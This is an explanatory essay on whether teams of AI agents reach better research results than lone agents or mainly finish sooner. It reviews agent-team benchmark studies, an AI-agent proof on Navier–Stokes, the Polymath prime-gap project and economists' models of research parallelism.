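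The search for facts is an exception. The lone agent hardly improved when it had to keep going, while eight separate agents scored far above it and well above the team. A search that starts in the wrong place may never find the fact, but another search may find it quickly. This supports starting again, which a lone agent could also do. On the professional tasks, separate attempts helped little, but the team scored four points higher than the lone agent with the same number of tokens, perhaps because each member could concentrate on one part of the job.

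The team's clear advantage was speed. Over 12 benchmarks, it reached about the same average score as the lone agent with equal tokens, in a third of the calculated time. A proof took the team 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 for the lone agent. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from a reading speed of 15,000 tokens per second and a writing speed of 50. At those speeds, an agent that writes 90,000 tokens needs 30 minutes just to write them, while two agents that write half each can finish in 15 minutes if neither has to wait for the other.

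In practice, the agents in a team do wait for one another. Between 26% and 50% of a team's tokens were on its *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The share was 65% on the shortest tasks, which were answers to medical questions. If half the tokens are on that path, writing the rest in parallel can at most about double the speed. This explains why nine agents were about three times as fast as one, rather than nine times. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team because each did the whole job and the model then had to read all eight attempts.

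The results depend on the model. Zarov and colleagues put two models without this training, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same kind of organisation. Each did worse than it did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with average losses of 2.7 and 5.2 points. The cause may be unfamiliarity with the software rather than a general inability to cooperate. A team may also gain nothing from extra computing. In the household tasks of *At Equal Inference Cost*, a team with two to three times as much computing as a single agent only tied with it, at 73.9%.

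### One agent with sixteen processors

Some projects are slow because experiments take time to run, even though the researcher could think of the next one immediately. SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs on different cloud services, tested how much a single agent gains from running many experiments at the same time. The task was *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent edits the training program for a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model improves. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

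Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code worked on this for about eight hours with 16 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI training runs. It submitted about 910 experiments and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974. SkyPilot reports that one GPU would have taken about 72 hours, nine times as long. The 16 GPUs used about 128 GPU-hours in total, 1.8 times as much hardware time as the single GPU would have used.

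SkyPilot simulated the one-GPU search rather than running it. The agent completed about 90 experiments an hour with 16 GPUs and would have completed about 10 with one. The ninefold speed-up is the ratio of those rates, so SkyPilot seems to have assumed that an agent with one GPU would run the same experiments.

SkyPilot also argues that the extra GPUs changed how the agent searched. With 16, it tried six widths for the language model in one batch, saw that wider was better, and picked the best. With one GPU, it might have tried a single new width, seen no improvement and moved on. If so, the simulated baseline is wrong, and a real search on one GPU could have taken much longer than 72 hours or stalled at a worse score. It could also have been quicker, because an agent that sees each result before choosing the next experiment can skip many that a large batch would include. An agent with one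 GPU can still test six widths in a row, which takes about half an hour.

The first 200 or so experiments lowered the score by 0.022, but the last 200 lowered it by less than 0.0001. Even the small gains just before that are doubtful, because three of the 16 GPUs were a faster type. The same program scored about 0.005 lower on those GPUs because it got through more training in five minutes. The total gain from the 420th experiment onwards was 0.003, and the agent was moving its best candidates to the faster GPUs during that time. SkyPilot has a commercial interest in running jobs in parallel, so a baseline measured by someone else would be useful. The run shows that one agent can keep many machines busy, but it doesn't test whether more agents would have found a better program.

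### A thousand agents with six hours

The largest test seems to offer the strongest evidence that parallel workers raise the best result a team can reach. In *Agensh* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave teams of up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild some of the hardest programs in ProgramBench. All the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and received the same instructions, and none was in charge. Each agent announced which part of the program it would work on, wrote and tested the code, merged it into the shared version, then chose something else to work on. The agents also posted short notes on a shared board about what they had confirmed and which ideas had failed.

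One agent's copy of pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, passed 33.9% of the hidden tests. Copies made by teams of 128 and 1,024 agents passed 50.9% and 55.1%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that adding agents can "expand the frontier of general intelligence", but they stopped every team after six hours, so the results show only how far each team got in that time.

The agents joined one at a time, every 30 seconds during the first hour and every three seconds after that, so the last of the 1,024 joined after about an hour and three-quarters. The agent-hours in the table account for these staggered starts. The table also shows the average share of tests passed on the five hardest programs, and the time of the first half-hourly check in which the copy of pandoc passed more than 30% of its tests.

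| Agents | Total agent-hours | Average score on five programs | Pandoc copy above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 19.3% | after more than two hours |
| 8 | 48 | 20.7% | at 90 minutes |
| 32 | 188 | 26.5% | at 60 minutes |
| 128 | 700 | 28.8% | at 30 minutes |

The team of 128 reached 30% at least four times as fast as the lone agent, although only about 60 of its members had started by then. But the lone agent needed the least work. It passed 30% within its six agent-hours, while the team of eight was still below 30% after nearly eight agent-hours. The team of 128 had put in about 15 agent-hours when it was first seen above that level. Up to 30%, the teams got the same result sooner but with more total work, which is consistent with the argument for speed.

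The lone agent got no higher than 34%, so we can't tell whether it would have levelled off there or gone on to reach 51% or more. Zhan and colleagues plot only the first two hours, so the curves don't show whether the smaller teams had stopped improving when time ran out. On pandoc, the lone agent did keep improving after two hours, from below 30% to 33.9% four hours later, or about one point an hour. At that pace, it would have matched the 128 agents within a day of starting. It would probably have taken longer, because progress normally slows down, but the lone agent could work for 29 days before using as many agent-hours as the team of 128.

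The team of 1,024 used about 4,840 agent-hours, or nearly seven months of work for one agent. That was about seven times as many as the team of 128 used, and the larger team passed another 4.1% of the tests. The deadline may have held it back more than it did the smaller teams, because all its members were working at once for only three and a half hours before Zhan and colleagues told everyone to stop adding features and merge what they had. Its score was never close to perfect, so longer runs could have shown a difference in the best score each team could reach.

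The largest gain also came at larger team sizes than in Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, where going from one agent to ten made the most difference. Over the five programs here, eight agents did little better than one, and the largest gain came between eight and 32. The programs are very large (the original PHP has about 2.8 million lines of code), so extra agents have plenty of separate parts to build. But the paper gives only one score for each team size and program, and repeated runs could change the size of these gains.

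### Lone agents that stop too soon

Parallel workers do not always save time. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams outscored a lone agent on ProgramBench but could take far longer to finish. Each team's lead agent started four or five workers on average. In the version where the lead waited for all of them to finish before continuing, the team took 3.5 times as long as the lone agent with minimal instructions and 3.8 times as long with detailed ones.

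The lone agent probably scored lower because it stopped early. It used its tools only about 20 times per program, while the teams used theirs between 44 and 140 times. The test did not require both sides to meet the same deadline, do the same amount of work or continue until their progress levelled off. The lone agent might have scored as well as the teams if it had worked for as long.

Zhan and colleagues also found that a lone agent would rarely keep working for six hours. Whenever it tried to stop, they sent it an automatic message saying that there was always new work and that it should try the original program on inputs it had not tested yet. Team members got a similar message after ten idle minutes. Without these messages, the lone agent's score would have levelled off much earlier, and a reader could have mistaken its decision to stop for the limit of its ability.

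An operator who lets a lone agent decide when it has finished may well get a better program from a team, but should first try telling the agent to continue. In Zarov and colleagues' tests, that recovered most of a team's advantage. It doesn't always work, though. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a second attempt helped much more than a longer first one.

### Twelve hours on open-ended tasks

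The tasks in ProgramBench and BrowseComp have known answers, so every competent group may end up near the same score. Zarov and colleagues also used 49 open-ended research and engineering tasks from EdgeBench. They ran a lone agent and organisations with up to two, four and eight hires four times each on every task, for up to 12 hours of derived time. The total of 784 runs is much larger than in most tests of teams.

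They fitted the average progress of each group with the EdgeBench researchers' formula,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets the shape of the curve. Each group had its own ceiling in the fit. This matters because a formula with one common ceiling would have assumed from the start that teams can only add speed.

The lone agent started fastest, reaching half of its ceiling in 18 minutes. The organisations took 20 to 23 minutes because they had to plan and hire. After about 24 minutes, the organisations with two or four hires overtook the lone agent and stayed ahead. At 12 hours, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.185 for the lone agent, 0.192 with two hires, 0.198 with four and 0.181 with eight.

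The two smaller organisations trailed early and led at the end. This is some evidence that teams can raise the best result, because teams that only added speed should have led early and lost their lead later. But the final leads are only 0.007 and 0.013, and the largest organisation finished last. Zarov and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage.

The curves also may not have finished rising. With a t_mid of 18 minutes and β equal to 1, a group reaches 98% of its ceiling in 12 hours. With β equal to 0.5, it reaches only 86%, and the missing 14% is larger than any of the gaps between the groups. The organisations also had more agents for the same 12 hours, and Zarov and colleagues did not run a lone agent with equal tokens on these tasks. A lone agent with more time or a few fresh starts could plausibly close a gap of one point.

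Researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found a larger effect in a paper released on 17 September 2026, according to Understanding AI. Teams scored higher than lone agents on certain benchmarks even when the lone agents had plenty of time and resources, and there was one task that only a team completed. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Results like these are the hardest to explain by speed alone, because a shortage of time can't account for the lone agents' lower scores.

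If only a team finished a task, that doesn't prove one agent couldn't. The lone agents may have been unlucky, or they may have spent the extra time on one long session instead of fresh starts. Understanding AI leaves open whether the finding holds beyond a few examples.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Workers | Total work | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench (Anthropic) | 1 and 3 | More tokens for the team | Close to run-to-plateau | Scores converged; the team reached 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast |
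| Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp (Anthropic) | 1 and 5 | Limits of 10 million tokens for the lone agent and 5 million for the team | Each side stopped at its answer or its limit | 84.3% and 85.4%; the team took a fifth of the time |
| Opus 5.5 (Understanding AI) | 10, 30 and 100 | 20, 60 and 200 agent-hours at two hours | Equal-deadline, then longer | 100 agents led at two hours; the others caught up |
| Avalon-M1 on 12 benchmarks (Zarov and colleagues) | 1 and up to 9 | Same number of written tokens | Equal-work | Similar average scores; the team was about three times as fast |
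| Avalon-M1 on EdgeBench (Zarov and colleagues) | 1 and up to 3, 5 and 9 | More agents for the same 12 hours | Equal-deadline, perhaps near a plateau | 0.185, 0.192, 0.198 and 0.181 |
| Autoresearch (SkyPilot) | One agent with 1 or 16 GPUs | 72 and 128 GPU-hours | Time to the same score | Nine times as fast as a simulated baseline |
| Agensh on pandoc (Zhan and colleagues) | 1, 128 and 1,024 | 6, 700 and 4,840 agent-hours | Equal-deadline | 33.9%, 50.9% and 55.1% |
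| *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* | 1 and about 5 or 6 | About 20 tool calls for the lone agent and 44 to 140 for the team | Each side stopped when it chose to | The team scored higher but could take 3.5 to 3.8 times as long |

How far a team outscores a lone agent depends heavily on how much work the lone agent was allowed, or made, to do. The gap is widest in Agensh, where the lone agent did less than 1% as much work as either large team. It is much smaller in Zarov and colleagues' equal-work tests and disappears in Anthropic's test on ProgramBench. These results favour the view that teams mostly reach the same result sooner. The Microsoft and Berkeley paper is the main evidence against that view, and the results for the smaller organisations on EdgeBench add a little more.

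Adding workers increases speed, but by a factor well below the number of workers. Three agents were 1.8 times as fast as one, teams of up to nine were about three times as fast, and even in SkyPilot's simulated comparison, 16 GPUs gave only a ninefold speedup. The one apparent exception is a BrowseComp test in which five agents took a fifth of the time, but each agent had a much lower token limit. If these ratios carry over to larger teams, a forecaster who multiplies the speed of one agent by the number of agents will greatly overestimate the team's speed.

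But almost all the evidence on whether teams raise the best result comes from teams of fewer than ten. Nobody ran a lone agent for the seven months that would match the work of Agensh's largest team, and the agents that caught up with 100 copies of Opus 5.5 were in groups of ten or more. Scores may also have converged in some tests because the solutions already existed. Each program in ProgramBench has a working version, and every question in BrowseComp has a known answer, so a lone agent can reach the same score by checking one more feature or web page at a time. A mathematician who lacks the idea for a proof may have no similar list of things to check.

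## First solutions to hard mathematical problems

First solutions to mathematical problems are a natural place to look for teams that got further than one worker could, because no single worker had solved those problems before, even slowly. But each first solution happens only once, and there is usually no smaller team that tried the same problem under the same conditions to compare with.

### Gaps between prime numbers

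Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, but nobody has proved it. Until 2013 nobody had even proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number, however large. That spring Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had worked on the problem alone, proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than 70 million.

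Zhang had not tried to make the number small. In June, Terence Tao and other mathematicians set out to reduce it through Polymath, a series of collaborations open to anyone through blog comments and a wiki. By the end of July they had lowered it to 4,680.

The job suited a group because people could improve different parts of Zhang's argument separately. The argument starts from a pattern of k numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6. Zhang proved that if k is large enough and the pattern is suitable, there are infinitely many whole numbers n for which adding n to every number in the pattern gives at least two primes. Those two primes are at most the pattern's width apart. Zhang's k was 3.5 million. Some participants used computers to find narrower patterns, some found ways to make the proof work with a smaller k, and others strengthened Zhang's estimate of how evenly the primes fall into sequences such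 as 1, 5, 9, 13. By the end of July, k was 632, and there is a suitable pattern of 632 numbers with a width of 4,680.

One person with all the necessary skills could presumably have made the same improvements more slowly, but few people had all of those skills. The best estimates relied on deep theorems by Pierre Deligne, and without those theorems the group got only as far as 14,950. Someone who didn't know how to apply them might have got no further.

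Progress had nearly stopped when James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, announced a bound of 600 in November. He had found a better way to weight the candidates for n, which cut k to 105. His method did not depend on Zhang's estimate of how the primes are distributed, or on the group's improvements to it. Tao independently found much the same method at about the same time. The Polymath group, now including Maynard, then refined the new method and reached 246 by the following April.

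| Date | Who | Bound on the gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2013 | Zhang | 70,000,000 | none earlier |
| July 2013 | Polymath | 4,680 | about 15,000-fold |
| November 2013 | Maynard | 600 | 7.8-fold |
| April 2014 | Polymath | 246 | 2.4-fold |

The group's first effort produced a 15,000-fold reduction, much larger than Maynard's 7.8-fold one, but anyone who worked through Zhang's method carefully could have achieved most of it. Maynard made his reduction after a capable group had almost run out of improvements. Zhang and Maynard each changed what the best available method could reach, and both times the group then pushed the method close to its limit.

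The group also found that the new method gives a bound of 6 if a strong but unproven conjecture about the distribution of primes is true. The true answer is probably 2, but a known obstacle, the parity problem, prevents methods of this kind from going below 6, however many people work on them.

This history mostly supports the view that extra workers add speed, with an exception for the specialists whose knowledge the others lacked. It doesn't show that groups cannot find new methods, since working with the group didn't stop Tao, its best-known member, from finding one.

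### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by AI agents that a singularity can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is one of the forms of the question that the institute accepts.

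OpenAI started the work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It assigned groups of agents to all the open prize problems and a few related ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

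A group of nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the prize problems, moved agents from the others to it, and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on in new prompts. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

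This combination of separate groups and occasional exchange resembles the arrangements that did well in the experiments on sharing results. The announcement doesn't include a breakdown of who did what inside the winning group, but it lists totals of about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages for the Navier–Stokes effort. If 10,000 agents produced these, each wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages on average, or one message every 20 minutes. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so unless most messages went to many agents at once, the great majority of pairs never had any contact.

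If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of work for one agent. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem during the run. Someone who already knew the route to the proof would need only a small part of that work, and nobody has published how much went into failed approaches.

The agents also started from advanced earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build a flow from an infinite series of layers that are each well behaved but together develop a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their construction was not smooth enough for the prize. The remaining task was to find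 a similar construction with a smooth force.

So two people had supplied the method, as Zhang and Maynard had for prime gaps. The parallel isn't exact, because making the force smooth may have required a new idea. Two other people were close behind. By 22 August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with several AI models, had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

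### What people have checked

GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can check the mathematics by running the Lean proof, but the Clay Institute and other mathematicians must decide whether the proof meets the terms of the prize. People must also confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean checks only the statement it is given.

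On 10 September the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone, but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". By 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

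A readable version would also help answer the question of team size. It might show whether the proof joins many pieces that agents could have found separately, or depends on one idea that a single agent had and thousands of others then worked out. Maynard, who had cut the prime gap to 600, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

### How much credit the team deserves

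Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. According to Understanding AI's report on the interview, 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not made the comparison because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

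Brown's explanation of why OpenAI uses teams of agents is close to the argument for speed. He told Patel in *Noam Brown* (2026) that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Several agents can do the thinking at the same time, though less efficiently because no single agent has the whole context. He also said there was no very good science on teams of this size.

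The 10% is hard to interpret. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and the new model might have failed in 88 hours with only one. In that case both the model and the team were necessary to find the proof in that time, and no percentage divides the credit properly. Brown may mean that one copy of the model would have found the proof eventually, as Understanding AI suggests. Or he may mean that a better model improves results more than extra agents do, which could be true even if a lone agent would never have succeeded. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to credit the model, since the model is its main product.

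The Euler result gives Brown's view some support. Nearly 100 agents worked for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours in total. That was less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes, yet they solved a problem OpenAI had not expected them to solve. The model could evidently do difficult original mathematics with far fewer agents. But OpenAI had included the Euler problem because it was easier, so the result can't show that 100 agents would have been enough for Navier–Stokes.

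If the team added only speed and lost nothing to coordination, 1,000 agents would have needed up to 880 hours, or 37 days, for the same work. The problem had been open for about 90 years, so this delay would have mattered mainly because rivals were so close. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results just before midnight on 7 September, and other groups could have built on them. OpenAI might have found the same proof in October, after another group had already done so.

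First solutions are generally difficult to use as evidence that parallel workers raise the best result research can reach. A very fast team will collect many first solutions even if all its rivals would have solved the same problems later.

### Was such a large team necessary?

The opposing reading is that if only a very large team has ever solved a problem, that is at least some evidence that the problem needed one. People had worked on Navier–Stokes for decades, and the solution came within days of OpenAI putting thousands of agents on it. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese report of the same interview, Brown had noticed that the length of the mathematical tasks models could do was growing about tenfold a year, and had expected a Millennium Prize Problem to be solved around 2028. The team's extra work may also be why the solution came two years earlier than that.

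A large team's success does not show that the problem needed a large team. Suppose that, before the run, someone gives equal odds to three possibilities: 1,000 agents are enough, only a team of about 10,000 can do it, or even 10,000 will fail. If the team of 10,000 then succeeds, the last possibility is ruled out, and the other two rise from a third to a half each. The success is therefore equally good evidence that the large team was necessary and that a tenth of it would have been enough.

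A failure by a smaller team would be much more informative. Suppose a team of 1,000 agents would have an 80% chance of succeeding if that many were enough. If the team worked under the same conditions and failed, the probability that 1,000 were enough would fall from a half to a sixth. No such failure is on record. Mathematicians who tried before 2026 were not running this model, and any smaller groups of agents that tried in the first two days did not have the Euler solution.

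OpenAI also moved agents to Navier–Stokes because the Euler result had made it look promising, so the team was large partly because success already seemed likely. More than half of the effort's roughly 300 billion tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to the other five open prize problems. Those attempts may have ended too early to count as failures, but they show that the new model and a lot of parallel work were not enough by themselves.

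Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that large teams of agents will greatly increase what AI can do, objects that the number of agents is only a count of how many OpenAI ran, and that someone still has to measure what the extra ones contributed. The usual test would be to repeat the run with fewer agents. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes part alone would cost $6.5 million. Anyone repeating the run would also have to keep the agents from learning anything about the published proof.

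Later attempts at other problems suggest that the first solver's only advantage is often having tried the problem first. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that Claude Fable, an already public model, reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, working on its own with a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge works for the company that makes Fable, and nobody had yet published a like-for-like comparison. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, who wrote that two existing models had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat windows.

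A second solver has some help even without seeing the proof, because the announcement shows which problems are within reach. Fable also apparently had still not solved about half of the ten problems after a day. Still, these cases are a reason not to infer what a problem requires from what its first solver used.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

A collection of problems gives a less selective picture than a single famous success, because the failures count too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 statements for AI models to prove or disprove. They come from problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, and all were open in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solutions would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The models have to write their proofs in Lean.

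Each model gets one attempt per statement, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The agent has no network access but has the text of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five models in the first test, scored 3% (two of the 68 statements). The agent can hand parts of the work to subagents, so this score is not strictly that of a lone agent.

Astra's score is weak evidence of the best that one agent could do, because $300 is a small budget. At the price Willison used, it buys at most six million output tokens, less than half of what the average agent wrote in the Navier–Stokes run. For what the whole Navier–Stokes effort would cost, Astra could attempt each of the 68 statements about 300 times, and it would almost certainly solve a problem that it solves in only 1% of attempts.

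Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, separates its official runs from its own attempts with larger budgets or different arrangements of agents, and from solutions found elsewhere. Many of the solutions from elsewhere came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs in October. Comparing the 17 solutions with the two by one agent doesn't show whether larger teams do better, because the later solvers may have had better models, more money, more attempts or access to newer research, and Epoch's list doesn't record how many agents worked on each solution.

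Epoch could run a proper comparison on the same problems by giving a communicating team of 100 agents $30,000 for each statement, and 100 separate agents $300 each per statement. The separate attempts would stand in for one agent starting afresh 100 times, which would take 300 days per problem. If the team solved statements that the separate agents could not, communication would be the likely reason. A third group, whose agents restart with their notes, would test whether one agent could get the same benefit from its own earlier work. For all 68 statements, each group would cost up to about $2 million, less than one repeat of the Navier–Stokes run at public prices.

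## How the pace of research depends on the number of researchers

A proof is complete once someone has found it, but technology as a whole has no such end point. Economists therefore ask how fast it improves, and how much faster it would improve with more researchers. They often use this equation:

growth of technology = αS^λ A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, such as a country's output from a given amount of labour and machinery, or the efficiency of a piece of software. Its growth is its percentage increase per year. S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

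The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why such a term is necessary for research but not for manufacturing. Twice as many workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods, because they can do the same things twice. If two research teams do the same work, they produce the same paper twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by 41%, and if it is 0, doubling them has no effect.

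The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, researchers who used to improve a technology by 2% a year will manage only 1% a year once it is twice as good.

Charles Jones introduced λ in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In earlier models, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubled the growth rate. Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in American research had risen about fivefold since 1950, yet the economy was not growing any faster. In his equation, the yearly increase in A is δS^λ A^φ, where δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the equation above, with β equal to 1 − φ.

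### A pace with no ceiling

If the number of researchers stays the same and β is above zero, the time they need to raise technology from A₀ to any higher level A₁ is

t = (A₁^β − A₀^β)/(αβS^λ).

The number of researchers appears only in the denominator, so a hundred times as many researchers reach every level 100^λ times as fast. Adding researchers changes only the speed, because the equation has no ceiling and even one researcher would eventually pass any level. A value of λ therefore can't show whether a large group would find something that a small group never could, since the equation assumes that the small group would eventually find it too.

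| Researchers | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.7 | Pace if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times as many | 10 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 10,000 times as many | 100 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 million times as many | 1,000 times | 16,000 times | 1 million times |

Suppose that β is 1 and that today's researchers improve a technology by 2% in the first year. They would need 50 years to double it. A hundred times as many researchers would need five years if λ is 0.5, two years if it is 0.7 and six months if it is 1. The larger group would use ten times as many researcher-years as today's researchers to get the same result if λ is 0.5, and four times as many if it is 0.7.

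The larger group would still look far more capable if both groups were compared after the same amount of time. With λ at 0.5, it would make the technology 11 times as good in 50 years, while the smaller group would only double it. But the smaller group would reach the same level after 500 years.

The choice of λ also matters for forecasts of fast progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If the human workforce would otherwise have stayed the same size, doing this in a decade means working at ten times the pace, which takes 10 times as many researchers if λ is 1, 27 times if it is 0.7 and 100 times if it is 0.5. But human research effort is growing, and the AI researchers would have to make up for that growth too. If it would have grown by 4% a year,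 the total workforce would need to be about 130, 310 or 1,000 times today's, respectively.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. A single value of λ for all research is therefore an average over fields that may respond very differently.

### Why λ is hard to measure in human research

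The obvious way to estimate λ is to compare the growth of technology with the growth in the number of researchers, but this reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If technology grows at a steady rate g while the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the rise in S^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), which means that

λn = βg.

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%. Then β is four times λ, but a λ of 1 with a β of 4 fits the data as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 2. If the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, the pace would at first rise a hundredfold if λ is 1, but only tenfold if λ is 0.5. Data from decades of steady growth are therefore little help in predicting the effect of such a jump.

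Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their main calculations set λ to 1, which attributes the whole decline in output per researcher to ideas getting harder to find. A lower λ would attribute some of the decline to researchers duplicating one another's work.

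Other economists have estimated how the number of patents increases with research spending. Samuel Kortum noted in 1993 that published estimates of the exponent relating the two ran from about 0.1 to 0.6. This range implies that a hundred times the spending would produce patents at about 1.6 to 16 times the pace. Patents are a poor measure of progress, since some are worth far more than others, and part of any extra spending may go to higher wages rather than more researchers.

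Even a good estimate for people might not apply to AI agents. When a country greatly expands its research workforce, the new researchers may be less able than the existing ones, which lowers the measured λ. A new copy of an AI model is as able as the others. But people bring different knowledge, while copies of one model make similar mistakes. Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

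### Too many researchers to use at once

Trammell mainly objects to treating λ as a constant. If λ were constant, doubling the number of researchers would always raise the pace by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

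He therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. The limit depends on what he calls *parallelization technology*, which is anything that helps people or agents divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Better software for running agent teams would raise the limit, and so would an accurate simulator of the factory, since engineers could test many changes at once. Adding researchers beyond the limit would not speed up research until someone raised the limit.

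Amdahl's law also gives reason to doubt that λ is constant. If 5% of a job must be done serially, 16 workers are 9.1 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.80. A hundred workers are 16.8 times as fast (λ = 0.61), and 10,000 workers are 20 times as fast (λ = 0.33). Anyone who applied the λ measured on 16 workers to 10,000 would expect them to be about 1,500 times as fast as one.

Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If so, historical data contain few signs of a limit on how many researchers can work together, even if that limit would matter a great deal for billions of agents. The limit may be much higher for AI agents than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records. Trammell expects automation to raise the limit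 in one large jump, but not to remove it.

### Ord's estimate for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimated in a post called *Swarm Scaling* (2026) that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI reports that he considered this very much in line with economists' estimates for people.

Ord compared the number of tokens that teams and lone agents needed to perform equally well. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that a team of four used about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, or about half as many per member. If the members all worked at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time.

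These numbers give λ if we suppose that N agents using t tokens each perform as well as one agent using N^λ × t tokens. Each agent in the team of four used half as many tokens as the lone agent, so 4^λ = 2 and λ is 0.5. Similarly, having ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. Ord points out that the shortfall keeps growing. A hundred times as many agents are equivalent to one agent with 10 to 25 times the tokens.

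This method assumes that the lone agent could match the team's score given enough tokens. If no number of tokens would get a lone agent to that score, λ would be undefined. Such an estimate therefore can't be evidence that teams only add speed.

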